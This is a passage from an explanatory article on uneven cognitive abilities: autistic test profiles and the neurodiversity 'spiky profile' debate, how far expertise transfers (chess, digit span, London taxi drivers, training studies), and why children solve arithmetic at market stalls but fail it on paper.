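Results varied widely between studies. Meta-analysts measure this with I², the share of the variation between studies that is not due to sampling luck. It was 82–93% for the autistic samples in Ferreira and colleagues' analysis and 92–98% in Wilson's. When Wilson adjusted for each sample's nonverbal reasoning, I² fell to 0% for autistic children but only to 54–89% for autistic adults. This suggests that the samples of children differed mainly in overall level, while the samples of adults also differed in the shape of their profiles. Individual studies can also depart from the usual pattern. *Neurocognitive endophenotypes in neurodevelopmental disorders* reports that autistic children averaged 82 for working memory,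 compared with 90 for other children, but finds no reliable difference in processing speed.

A low processing speed score can reflect poor hand control rather than slow thinking, because the Wechsler speed tests involve working quickly with a pencil. Wilson cites research in which autistic people fell further behind on timed tasks that demanded more movement. They may have a relative strength in inspection time, which measures how briefly someone can see a shape and still identify it.

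The way studies selected participants may also exaggerate the dip. Most studies excluded people with low overall IQs, and verbal and perceptual scores count for more in overall IQ than memory and speed do. The exclusions therefore removed more people with weak reasoning than with weak memory or speed. Wilson thinks the drop in processing speed is probably too large for this alone to explain.

### Why averages can't settle the question

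Suppose one person is 2 SDs above average in arithmetic and 2 SDs below in vocabulary, and another has the opposite pattern. Their average profile is flat, but it describes neither of them. Neuropsychologists call this an averaging artifact.

An average can also mislead about a single ability. *Comparison of cognitive ability and its distribution* (Doi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) examined 516 autistic men in Tokyo whose verbal scores averaged about 108. A statistical model divided them into 397 men averaging 115 and 119 men averaging 83. These groups may not be two natural types, since such models can also split a single lopsided distribution in two, but 108 is still a poor description of many of the men.

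The average autistic profile would add surprisingly little to a person's scatter. In the earlier illustrations, an ordinary person's scores had a spread of about 0.74 SDs (a variance of 0.55). Ferreira and colleagues' four averages have a spread of about 0.37 SDs, which is a variance of 0.14. If every autistic person had this average pattern on top of ordinary individual variation, the variances would add, and the spread would be

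√(0.55 + 0.14) ≈ 0.83 SDs

That is only about 12% more than usual. Any further unevenness must come from strengths and weaknesses that differ between autistic people, which cancel out in a group average. To detect them, researchers have to measure how much each person's scores vary across tests and compare that with the variation in similar non-autistic people on the same tests.

### Comparing individuals

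Towgood, Meuwese and colleagues came close to this comparison in *Advantages of the multiple case series approach* (2009). They obtained 77 test scores from each of 21 adults with Asperger's syndrome, a former diagnosis now part of autism, and 22 non-autistic adults of similar age, sex and IQ. The group averages differed at the usual 5% level of significance on only six of the 77 scores, and chance alone would produce about four such differences.

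The autistic adults differed more from one another than the controls did. On the Wechsler arithmetic subtest, 29% of the autistic adults scored more than 2 SDs above the control group's average, and 19% scored more than 2 SDs below it. Across all 77 scores, the median autistic adult had 8 that were at least 2 SDs above or below the control average, while the median control had 3. Many autistic adults had both very high and very low scores. The groups had similar IQs, so a difference in overall ability can't easily explain the result.

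Still, 8 versus 3 exaggerates the difference, because a small increase in spread produces many more extreme scores. In a bell curve, about 3.5 of 77 scores fall at least 2 SDs from the average. An SD only about 1.3 times as large would raise that to 9, the autistic adults' mean. Most of their additional extreme scores were low, and the groups did not differ significantly in the number of high ones. The groups also overlapped a lot, with 2 to 25 extreme scores per person among the autistic adults and 0 to 11 among the controls.

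The comparison also favored the controls because the norms came from their own scores, and a small group tends to look normal against its own norms. Towgood and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the autistic adults as the norm group and found no significant difference. If the choice of norms had explained the whole original difference, the controls should now have had more extreme scores. So the difference is probably real, but the original comparison may have exaggerated it.

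Other studies that used this method mostly measured how much autistic people differ from each other, not how uneven each person's abilities are. In Baez and colleagues' *Integrating intention and context* (2012), adults with Asperger's syndrome had a wider range on 34 of 78 measures than controls had on any measure. *Inter-individual cognitive variability in children with Asperger's syndrome* (Gonzalez-Gadea, Tripicchio and colleagues, 2014) tested 19 autistic children and 19 controls on Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles. The two groups had nearly the same average, but the autistic children's SD was more than twice as large. Five of the autistic children scored at least 2 SDs above the control average, and four scored at least 2 SDs below it.

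However, a group can be very diverse without any of its members being uneven. The autistic children who did best on Raven's matrices had a median of zero very low scores on the other tests, while those who did worst had a median of four. Some of the variety was therefore in overall level, with some children strong on most tests and others weak on most.

*Longitudinal Stability of Intellectual Functioning in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Prigge, Bigler and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler measure of unevenness within a person. It compares verbal with nonverbal IQ in 119 autistic people and 128 controls.

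| Gap at first test | Autistic people | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal IQ at least 15 points higher | 24% | 5% |
| Verbal IQ at least 15 points higher | 13% | 14% |
| Either | 37% | 19% |

Large gaps were about twice as common among the autistic people, and all of the extra gaps were in the same direction. The controls seem fairly ordinary, since about 20% of the general population would have a gap this large if verbal and nonverbal IQ correlate at 0.7. They did have to score within 1 SD of average on tests of IQ, language and memory, which could have made their profiles unusually even. Wilson also describes two small studies in which large gaps between indexes were about twice as common in autistic adults as in the norm sample.

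Some of this scatter may come from inconsistent performance rather than differences between abilities. Barneron, Saka and colleagues (2024), in *Increased intra-individual variability among individuals with ADHD*, compared about 3,000 people with ADHD and 200,000 without it on a university admissions test. Those with ADHD had larger differences between two sections that measured the same kind of reasoning. Many autistic people also have ADHD (up to 40% in one meta-analysis that Wilson cites), and few studies of autistic profiles have assessed ADHD properly. Towgood and colleagues doubt that lapses of attention explain their results, because lapses would not produce unusually high scores.

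### Peaks and special skills

Another way to look for unevenness is to count people with a marked strength. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014) counted two kinds of strength. A special isolated skill was an ability that parents said in an interview was, or had been, above both the person's general level and the level expected for their age. A perceptual peak was a score on a laboratory task at least one standard deviation (SD) above the person's own Wechsler IQ.

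Of 254 autistic people aged 2 to 39, 63% had at least one special isolated skill, according to interviews with their parents. Memory was the most common, at 53%, followed by visuospatial skill at 32%. The rate rose from 28% among children aged 2 to 5 to 78% among people aged 14 and over. The researchers did not interview parents of non-autistic people, so these figures can't show whether autistic people have more such skills than others. They also counted past skills, which raised the figures.

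The study of perceptual peaks did have controls. Participants judged small differences in pitch and copied block patterns designed to hide the edges between blocks. 58% of the autistic participants (23 of 40) had at least one peak, compared with 13% of the controls (5 of 38).

Much of that difference comes from the baseline. Meilleur and colleagues matched the groups on Raven's matrices, which left the autistic group 0.87 SDs lower in Wechsler IQ, and then measured peaks relative to Wechsler IQ. A rough calculation with bell curves suggests that even if both groups perceived equally well, the lower baseline alone would give more than a quarter of the autistic group a peak on each task, compared with under 10% of controls. The autistic group's actual rates were 47% for pitch and 38% for blocks. The autistic group was also better at judging pitch, by 0.73 SDs, so the peaks are not just an artifact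 of the baseline. But their perceptual scores were not unusually high relative to their Raven's scores.

### Raven's or Wechsler?

Whether an autistic person has a peak can depend on which test measures their general ability. In 2007 Michelle Dawson and colleagues reported that 38 autistic children scored an average of 30 percentile points higher on Raven's matrices than on the Wechsler test, and some scored more than 70 points higher. Non-autistic children had no such gap. Adults showed a similar contrast. Raven's puzzles involve choosing the piece that completes a pattern, which requires almost no language, while many Wechsler subtests require understanding spoken questions and answering aloud. Dawson and colleagues concluded that researchers had underestimated autistic intelligence.

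Later studies also found a gap, but its size varied. In 2009 Sven Bölte and colleagues tested 48 autistic people and found a much smaller gap, which appeared only in those with Wechsler IQs below 85. Selection could explain part of even that gap, because people chosen for a low score on one test usually do somewhat better on another. Meilleur and colleagues' autistic group averaged 0.70 SDs above the norm on Raven's and 0.39 SDs below it on the Wechsler test, while their controls did about equally well on both. They had included only people who scored above the 25th percentile on Raven's. In the general population, that selection would create a gap of only about 0.2 SDs if the tests correlate at 0.5. Laurent Mottron co-authored both this study and Dawson's, so it is not a fully independent replication.

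Raven's may be the fairer test, with the Wechsler score too low because of language and speed. Or Raven's may itself be one of the peaks, since it uses a single type of puzzle and good performance partly reflects skill at that puzzle. In de Jong's analysis, task-specific ability mattered about as much as g on the similar matrix subtest of the Wechsler test for children. The choice of test matters even among Wechsler tests. *Discrepancy between WISC-III and WISC-IV Cognitive Profile in Autism Spectrum* (Nader, Jelenic and Soulières, 2015) says that autistic children's measured IQs and profiles vary between tests much more than those of typically developing children. If so, an overall IQ summarizes autistic people's abilities less well than other people's.

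### The spiky profile

In *Cognitive Profile in Autism and ADHD*, Wilson calls the average autistic pattern "spiky", a word common in writing on neurodiversity. Neurodiversity is the idea that autism, ADHD, dyslexia and similar conditions are part of normal human variation and not simply defects. The idea grew out of autistic people's online communities in the 1990s, and the organizational psychologist Nancy Doyle applied it to employment in a 2020 review, *Neurodiversity at Work*. Doyle describes neurodivergent people as having large gaps between their strengths and weaknesses, and neurotypical people as having fairly flat profiles, with scores within one or two standard deviations of each other.

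In this view, how disabled someone is depends partly on how well their tasks and surroundings fit their profile. A student who reasons well but writes slowly may need more time in exams. An employee who struggles to remember spoken instructions can get them in writing, and an employer can replace a job interview with a trial of the work. The aim is to change the task where possible, instead of expecting the person to become good at everything.

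Doyle's definition doesn't separate neurotypical people from everyone else. Most of the healthy adults in Schretlen and colleagues' study had gaps well above two SDs, so they would not count as neurotypical. Defenders of the idea can reply that unevenness is a matter of degree, and the studies of individuals suggest that autistic people have more of it on average. But that supports a modest difference between overlapping groups, not a contrast between spiky and flat minds.

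A spiky profile is also not much use for diagnosis. Wilson notes that slow processing speed occurs in many neurological and psychiatric conditions, and that attempts to identify autistic people from their Wechsler profiles have had limited success. Doi and colleagues trained a program to distinguish autistic men from men with ADHD by their subtest scores. Given one man from each group, it would pick out the autistic man about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A supporter of neurodiversity can accept this, because the profile is meant for planning support, not for deciding who is autistic. But planning support depends more on the person's own scores than on the label, and differences between scores are less reliable than the scores themselves.

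A more serious objection is that the spiky profile leaves out autistic people with high support needs, some of whom speak little or need care around the clock. Ferreira and colleagues estimate that 26–30% of autistic people also have an intellectual disability, but they found full index scores for only three samples of such people, 102 in all, who scored far below average on every index. Critics worry that talk of hidden strengths makes autism sound like a mismatch with the workplace and distracts from people who will never have a job.

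Supporters reply that people deserve respect and support whether or not they have a marketable talent, and that changes to a person's surroundings can help at any level of ability. They can also point to the Raven's results, which suggest that verbal tests may underestimate some autistic people who speak little. That is a good reason to test people in more than one way, but not to assume that everyone with a low score has a hidden strength.

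Wilson found no studies that evaluated how much cognitive assessments help autistic people, so the benefits of fitting tasks to a person's measured profile are plausible but largely untested.

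## How far does expertise carry beyond what was practiced?

Expertise carries over to tasks that have a lot in common with the practiced one, but hardly at all to others. Practice can therefore give someone with no unusual talents or difficulties very uneven abilities.

### Chess positions and running times

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters could look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly, while weaker players could not. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. After one look, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon placed the same numbers of pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all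 three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

Their explanation is that masters see familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. A master's short-term memory holds only about five items, like anyone else's, but each item can be a chunk of four or five pieces, for a total of 20 or more. To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed the players as they put pieces on the board. They placed the pieces in quick bursts separated by pauses of two seconds or more, and the researchers treated each burst as a chunk. The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

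Fernand Gobet and Simon later reviewed similar experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* and found that strong players usually keep a small advantage even on random boards. The 1973 study had only one player at each level, so it could easily have missed this. The advantage fits the theory fairly well, because someone who knows 50,000 chunks will find a few of them on a random board by chance.

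Chess masters are already experts when they come to the laboratory, so these experiments can't rule out that they had unusual memories to begin with. K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon avoided this problem by turning a novice into an expert. They reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) that a student had increased his digit span, the longest string of digits he could repeat after one hearing, from 7 to 79. The student was Faloon, whom Ericsson describes in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as a typical undergraduate.

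Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, explain how he did it. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and made the next string one digit longer if Faloon got it right or one digit shorter if he didn't. For four days he repeated the digits to himself, as most people do, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. The next day his score jumped. Faloon, a good long-distance runner, had started to hear the digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later added ages and dates for digits that couldn't be times, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6, and 1943 was near the end of World War II.

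Each group of three or four digits now took up one place in his memory. But he could keep only three or four groups in order. With a few more digits that he repeated to himself, he could recall about 20. To get further, he arranged the groups into larger groups and worked through this structure when he recalled the digits. He reached about 80 digits after 25 months and more than 250 hours of practice.

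Chase and Ericsson tested this account by changing the digits. When they chose strings that didn't work as running times, Faloon's average span fell from about 16 to 13. When every group could be a running time, it rose from about 15 to 19.5. After three months of practice, they tested him with consonants, and he could repeat only about six. His short-term memory was no larger than before. The calendar savants who remembered years better than other people, but not words, had a similarly narrow advantage.

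Faloon's new skill would have badly misled a psychologist who gave him an intelligence test. A high score on the Digit Span subtest is supposed to indicate good working memory, but his would have reflected his knowledge of running. Most people's digit spans are close to seven, so even if the SD were as large as two digits, his span of 80 would be more than 36 SDs above average. The usual gap between a healthy person's best and worst tests is two or three SDs.

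### What taxi drivers gain and lose

London's taxi drivers provide a larger and more natural test. To get a license, they must learn the layout of about 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest, which usually takes three or four years. *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* (Woollett and Maguire, 2011) tested 79 men at the start of this training and 31 men who weren't training, then retested most of them three to four years later, when 41 of the trainees had qualified.

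At the start, the trainees who later qualified did not differ reliably from the others in IQ, memory or brain structure. Afterward, both those who qualified and those who failed were better than the controls at judging which London landmarks were closest together. Only those who qualified had more gray matter than before at the back of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation. They had trained for an average of 35 hours a week, compared with 17 for those who failed. Over about three years, that is roughly 5,800 hours compared with 2,600.

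The newly qualified drivers were now worse than the controls at redrawing a complicated figure from memory after half an hour. An earlier study, Woollett and Maguire's *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (2009), had found broader weaknesses in 20 working drivers. The table compares them with 20 other men of similar age and IQ, who serve as the norm group in the last column.

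| Test | Drivers' average | Controls' average | Difference (control SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging which London landmark is closer (out of 10) | 8.9 | 7.7 | +1.1 |
| Recognizing London landmarks (out of 48) | 41.1 | 37.6 | +0.5 |
| Repeating digits (scaled score) | 12.3 | 11.5 | +0.4 |
| Recalling short stories after a delay (percentile) | 68.7 | 69.1 | 0.0 |
| Learning pairs of words (scaled score) | 10.9 | 12.8 | −0.9 |
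| Redrawing a complex figure after 30 minutes (out of 36) | 19.7 | 24.9 | −0.9 |
| Recalling where 16 objects were after 30 minutes (out of 16) | 9.4 | 10.9 | −0.9 |

The differences for digits and stories are well within the range of chance. The landmark tests greatly understate the drivers' expertise, because the researchers needed tasks that the controls could do and so didn't ask anyone to plan a route across London.

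The losses are less certain than the gains. In 2009 the drivers did worse on one complex figure but not reliably worse on another, which Woollett and Maguire suggested was easier to remember in words. But in 2011 drivers did worse on this supposedly easier figure. Drivers with more years of experience didn't have worse memories than those with fewer, though the harm could all happen during training. Other expert navigators may not have the same losses. *Orienteering combines vigorous-intensity exercise with navigation to improve human cognition* cites research in which expert orienteers, who race across country with a map, reported better spatial memory than other people and no worse memory for events.

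Some of the drivers' skill carries over to other places. In Woollett and Maguire's *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* (2010), drivers and controls watched film of two overlapping routes through an unfamiliar Irish town. The drivers were no better at recognizing scenes, but they were better at putting landmarks in order along a route, and their sketch maps included an average of 9 of the 16 stretches of road, compared with 5 for the controls. The drivers may have brought useful planning habits with them. Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and Brunec (2025) report in *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning* that London drivers work out the complicated parts of a route in advance, which would help in any city.

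The same drivers had more trouble with changes to London itself. Woollett and Maguire showed them a familiar area of the city with invented new streets, using photographs of Bath for the new streets. The drivers' maps included 34% of the new stretches of road, compared with 57% in the Irish town. The comparison isn't exact, because one task used film and the other used photographs. But the drivers said they couldn't fit the new streets into the London they knew, and some remembered having the same problem when the Canary Wharf district opened.

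### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call it transfer when learning one task improves performance on another. Transfer is near if the tasks are similar, like finding your way around two cities, and far if they have little in common, like chess and algebra. Many educators once believed that studying a demanding subject such as Latin strengthened the whole mind, which would be far transfer.

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth tested this idea with simple tasks. Some people practiced marking every word on a page that contained both e and s. Others practiced judging the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. The rectangle group became much better at judging rectangles, but most of them improved less with other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice helps with a new task only to the extent that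 the two tasks share elements. For example, someone who knows what a rectangle of 49 square centimeters looks like can use that to judge a triangle, and someone who discovers that they always guess too low can correct for it with any shape.

Even among rectangles, practice didn't help equally with every size. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimeters for an area of 41 but only 3.1 for an area of 42. Ten guesses at each size are too few to prove much about that pair, but most of the people analyzed had more of these sudden jumps in error than chance could easily explain.

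Practice on one mental test does little to improve scores on others, even though scores on all mental tests correlate. Godfrey Thomson explained this correlation, known as the positive manifold, by proposing that tests draw on overlapping samples of small abilities. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.45 because they share 45% of these abilities. If practice equally improved everything the first test draws on, a gain of 1 SD on that test would bring a gain of 0.45 SD on the other. If practice improves only what is particular to the first test and leaves g unchanged, the other score won't change.

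Experiments on cognitive training mostly support the second possibility. In working memory training, people spend hours on tasks such as remembering sequences of positions, in the hope of also improving their reasoning or schoolwork. *Working memory training in typically developing children*, by Sala and Gobet, combined 41 studies with 2,375 children. The children got somewhat better at other memory tasks, and improved more on tasks that were more like the training. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, by Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, found effects close to zero on attention, intelligence, language and mathematics in 50 studies of a commercial program.

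If the control group in a training study does nothing, the trained group may improve because its members expect to or because they enjoy the attention. An active control group does some other engaging activity, which makes the comparison fairer. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier meta-analyses of training with working memory tasks, video games, music and chess. Far transfer was small at best, and it was zero once they used only active controls and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. No program or age group stood out. The typical study had about 20 people per group, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175, so many of the striking early results were probably due to chance.

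Music is the most disputed case. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of Sala and Gobet's data, argues that they left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the active control groups. It finds a statistically significant benefit from music lessons after correcting this. If that is right, music lessons help with some other tasks, but a benefit that includes near transfer isn't evidence that they make children better at mathematics.

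Schooling is much stronger evidence against the idea that training stays narrow. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. Some of the data came from reforms that made everyone stay in school longer, so the result isn't just due to brighter students choosing to stay.

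This doesn't necessarily contradict Thorndike and Woodworth, because IQ tests cover many things schools teach, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and how to work through unfamiliar questions. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary had found in 2015 that the benefits of education were better described as gains on particular tests than as a gain in g. So schooling may raise scores through a lot of near transfer, spread across many subjects and thousands of hours. Schooling is still an exception to the claim that training never improves more than one narrow skill.

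### Practice or selection?

Practice accounts for nearly all of the gap between an expert's specialty and their other abilities. Chess experts have to learn their 50,000 chunks. Faloon's digit span was average when he started, and the future taxi drivers knew no more about London's streets than other people, as far as the tests could detect.

Practice only partly explains why some experts are better than others. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara and colleagues combined studies of practice and performance and found that hours of practice accounted for only about a fifth to a quarter of the differences between people in games, music and sports. Practice could still produce almost all of a person's skill. If every student in a violin class has practiced for exactly 1,000 hours, practice accounts for none of the differences between them, even though none of them could play a note before they started.

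Selection has more influence on who becomes an expert, and in what field. Another participant in the digit-span study quit after a couple of weeks without finding a trick like Faloon's, and Faloon already knew a great deal about running. Only about half of the taxi trainees qualified. Those who gave up mostly blamed time, money or family, but Woollett and Maguire suspect that some found the memorizing too hard, and that those who qualified may have had brains that changed more readily. Their study can't separate the effect of such a difference from that of the extra hours of training. Among mathematically and verbally gifted teenagers, early strengths predicted the fields in which they later succeeded.

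Selection also affects what else experts are good at. People with high general ability learn most things faster, so they are more likely to become experts and to do well at other things. As Sala and colleagues point out, this explains why some people excel in several fields, so there is no need to assume far transfer. A chess master who is also good at mathematics probably didn't become good at mathematics by playing chess.

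## Why can people solve a problem at the market and fail it in class?

People learn arithmetic methods suited to a particular setting and often don't use them when the same calculation comes up elsewhere. A child who prices fruit correctly all day may fail the same multiplication on paper, and a good student may struggle to work out prices at a market stall. Laboratory studies of transfer compare different tasks, but here the mathematics is the same in both places, so the gap is within a single ability. The same was true of the AI models that got the kiwi problem wrong, though the human failures are easier to predict.

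### Coconuts at the stall and on paper

The classic evidence comes from *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985), a study of only five children, four boys and a girl aged 9 to 15, who sold produce on the streets of Recife, Brazil. The researchers posed as customers, asked for prices and change, and asked the children how they had worked them out. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal pencil-and-paper test based on the sums that child had solved at the stall. Some questions were bare sums and others were short word problems.

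| Type of question | Number of questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales at the stall | 63 | 98.2% |
| Word problems | 61 | 73.7% |
| Bare sums | 38 | 36.8% |

The children always took the formal test second, so practice should have made it easier. The researchers had reversed some of the sums or moved a decimal point, but the children did slightly better on these altered questions than on the unaltered ones. With so few children, only the difference between sales and sums given without context was statistically significant.

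One of the five was M, a 12-year-old coconut seller in the third grade. A customer asked M for the price of four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each, and M answered correctly. On the formal test, M multiplied 35 by 4 and got 200.

| Step | M at the stall | The school method | M on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three coconuts cost 105 | 4 × 5 = 20, so write 0 and carry 2 | 4 × 5 = 20, so write 0 and carry 2 |
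| 2 | Add 30 for the fourth, which makes 135 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 3 | Add the remaining 5 | 12 + 2 = 14 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Answer | 140 | 140 | 200 |

On paper, M added the carried 2 before multiplying instead of after. The 2 stands for 20, so M counted that 20 four times instead of once, and the answer was 60 too high. Nothing in the written digits shows the error. At the stall, every intermediate number was the price of some actual coconuts, and a seller would probably notice an extra 60 cruzeiros.

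M's street method, repeated addition, becomes very slow with large numbers. To work out the price of ten coconuts, M added the price of three at a time (105, 210, 315) and then the price of one more to reach 350. Brazilian third graders learn that they can multiply by ten by writing a zero on the end, but M didn't use that rule. Carraher and colleagues accept that school methods can be more powerful.

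Another child wrote down 420 + 80 and got 130. When the interviewer asked how, the child began to add aloud and soon corrected the answer to 500. The child already knew a method that worked but had not used it on the written sum.

Adults show similar gaps. The anthropologist Jean Lave edited a set of studies of arithmetic among shoppers, dieters and dairy workers, and Lave's *Introduction* describes the same people succeeding in one setting and failing in another. Lave and colleagues followed Californian grocery shoppers, who got 98% of their price comparisons right in the store but only 59% of the questions right on an arithmetic test. The store figure is somewhat inflated because a shopper can give up on a hard comparison and just buy something, whereas a skipped test question counts as wrong.

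### Sellers and students in India

In 2025 the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, with colleagues including the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, published a far larger study in *Nature*. According to The Hechinger Report, their field staff bought goods from more than 1,400 child sellers in Kolkata and Delhi. MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills* describes a typical purchase, in which potatoes cost 20 rupees per kilogram and onions 15. The customer asks for 800 grams of potatoes and 1.4 kilograms of onions, then pays with a 200-rupee note. The child has to work out that the potatoes cost 16 rupees and the onions 21, add these to get 37, and hand back 163.

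In Kolkata, 201 sellers correctly solved problems like this 95–98% of the time by their second try. On a standard written test, only 54% of them could do two subtractions with two-digit numbers, and 32% could also divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number.

*The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India*, an earlier paper by Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues on the Kolkata children, describes several checks on whether the sellers did the arithmetic themselves or had memorized their prices. The customers asked for unusual quantities and changed them between purchases. None of the children used pencil and paper, and someone else helped in no more than 5% of the sales. The researchers also read questions aloud to 117 of the children, including some about goods that almost none of them sold.

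| Spoken question | Correct by the second try |
|---|---|
| How many are left if you have 25 items and I buy 17? | 90% |
| What do 300 grams of oil at 100 rupees per kilogram and 800 grams of rice at 80 rupees per kilogram cost? | 54% |
| What is 53 minus 29? | 43% |
| What is 413 divided by 3? | 3% |

About half of the children priced the oil and rice correctly, which memorized prices can't explain. But half is far below the 95% they managed in real sales, so their skill depended partly on familiar goods or on the sale itself. The two subtractions are about equally hard, yet twice as many children correctly answered the one about items. Poor reading or writing can't be the reason, because the interviewers asked both questions aloud. The division question is less informative, since few sales involve a calculation as awkward as 413 ÷ 3.

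The sellers in this sample were probably better at market arithmetic than most. The researchers approached 285 children and left out 84 who didn't finish, and those children had made more mistakes in their sales. On the written test, though, the sellers' results were ordinary. About division, 32% of them could do it, compared with 29% of fifth and sixth graders in the surrounding state's rural areas. All their practice at selling had no obvious effect on their school arithmetic.

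Students without market jobs showed the opposite pattern. Among 200 students from 17 Delhi schools, 96% could solve typical problems with pencil, paper and unlimited time. Only 60% could do so in a pretend market, even with paper and unlimited time. A third study, with over 200 children in Delhi, gave both groups the same kinds of problem.

| Task | Working children | Students without jobs |
|---|---|---|
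| Market sale, with little time and no paper | 85% | 10% |
| Written subtraction and division | 45% | 59% |
| Spoken or written story about buying two vegetables, with no aids | About a third | Under 1% |

The sellers seem to take advantage of round numbers. To multiply 43 by 11, for example, they can take ten 43s and add one more. Round numbers made no difference to the students, who, according to Banerjee, had "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it".

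The *Nature* paper's title says that arithmetic skills "do not transfer" between the two settings. That is a little too strong, at least for the sellers, who were only 14 percentage points behind on written sums. The two groups also differed in ways besides their jobs, since many sellers had left school and the researchers couldn't randomly assign children to work or study. In *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, Geoffrey Saxe found some carryover among Brazilian candy sellers. Those who went to school used street methods on school problems and a few school methods in their selling. So children can connect the two kinds of arithmetic, but daily practice in one doesn't ensure that they will.

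### White bears

A similar contrast appears in reasoning. In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. One problem he gave them was a syllogism, an argument whose conclusion follows from two given statements. He told them that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north and always has snow. He then asked what color the bears there are.

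One man replied that he had seen a black bear and no others, and that each place has its own animals. When Luria pressed him, he said, "We always speak only of what we see." Another man said that only someone who had been there could answer. People with even a little schooling usually said the bears were white. Luria concluded that unschooled people's thinking was tied to practical experience, and that schooling and modern work made thinking more abstract.

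But the second man's refusal is itself a sound argument. Only people who have been to Novaya Zemlya can say what its bears look like, he has not been there, and so he can't say. He reasoned well, but from his own premise rather than Luria's. He may also have had good reason to be careful, because the Soviet government was forcing farmers onto collective farms at the time, and a stranger who presumably already knew the answers was asking him odd questions.

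Luria's comparison also did not isolate the effect of schooling, because the villagers who had been to school were often younger and had different jobs. The problem is worse in rich countries. *The Cognitive Consequences of Education* points out that age and years of education are almost perfectly correlated in the United States, so it is hard to separate the effect of school on children's thinking from the effect of growing up.

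Schooling and literacy usually come together too. In the 1970s Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found an exception among the Vai people of Liberia, who have had their own script since the 19th century. Vai speakers learned it from friends and relatives and used it for letters and business records. Some also learned Arabic to read the Quran, and some learned English at school. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare literate people who had never attended a Western-style school with people who had.

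*The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reported that schooling improved people's performance on syllogisms, and especially their ability to explain their answers, but reading the Vai script did not. Each kind of literacy had narrower benefits that matched how people used it. Vai readers were better at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it, which is a bit like writing a letter to someone far away. People who had memorized parts of the Quran were better at learning a list that grew by one word at a time. These gains look much like the near transfer that other kinds of practice produce.

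School might teach people to reason, or it might teach them to go along with premises they can't check. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris tested the second possibility in 2005 with Brazilian adults who had little or no schooling. The adults were more likely to accept unfamiliar premises, draw the right conclusion and justify it from what they had heard when the researchers presented the premises as facts about another planet. The new setting probably made clear that their own experience was irrelevant, since it can't have given them a new ability to reason.

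### Missing ability, unfamiliar conventions or context?

Sometimes people who do badly on school-type problems really lack the ability. *Diverse mathematical knowledge among indigenous Amazonians*, by O'Shaughnessy, Cruz Cordero and colleagues, combined data on more than 800 children of the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia. Only children who had been to school understood how counting gives the size of any collection. However, the researchers also found people in remote communities who could do arithmetic with fives, which matter in local trade, but failed with some smaller numbers that a textbook would introduce first.

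M understood the written question and tried to answer it, but used a half-learned method instead of a reliable one. A lack of ability can't explain the failure, because M had multiplied 35 by 4 correctly at the stall. Unfamiliar conventions explain the replies about bears well, but they can't explain much of M's failure.

This fits the idea that people store a skill together with the setting where they use it, so a customer asking for coconuts brings to mind a different method than a column of digits does. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2014), in *School mathematics and its everyday other*, credit studies of street mathematics with correcting outdated ideas about rationality and teaching, but doubt some of the theoretical conclusions researchers have drawn from them. Their caution is reasonable here, because saying that a skill is stored with its setting mostly redescribes the finding unless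 someone can say which features of the setting matter.

The evidence that speaking sums aloud helps is mixed. Speaking aloud helped the Brazilian child who had added 420 and 80, but the Kolkata children did no better on spoken sums than on written ones. Mentioning objects or money seems to help more, but not always enough. An 11-year-old in Recife, who had instantly priced six kilograms of watermelon, heard that one fisherman caught 50 fish and another caught five times as many. The child said the second fisherman caught 36 fish, instead of 250.

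The setting may determine which method a person tries first, but Banerjee and colleagues ask why someone whose school method fails doesn't then switch to the street method. Perhaps children don't realize they have failed, since the Recife children showed no sign of checking whether their written answers made sense. That can't be the whole explanation, because a second try at 53 minus 29 raised the success rate in Kolkata only from 31% to 43%. Some children may think of school sums as a separate activity with its own rules, in which the way they count money isn't a proper method.

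### Tests that measure schooling

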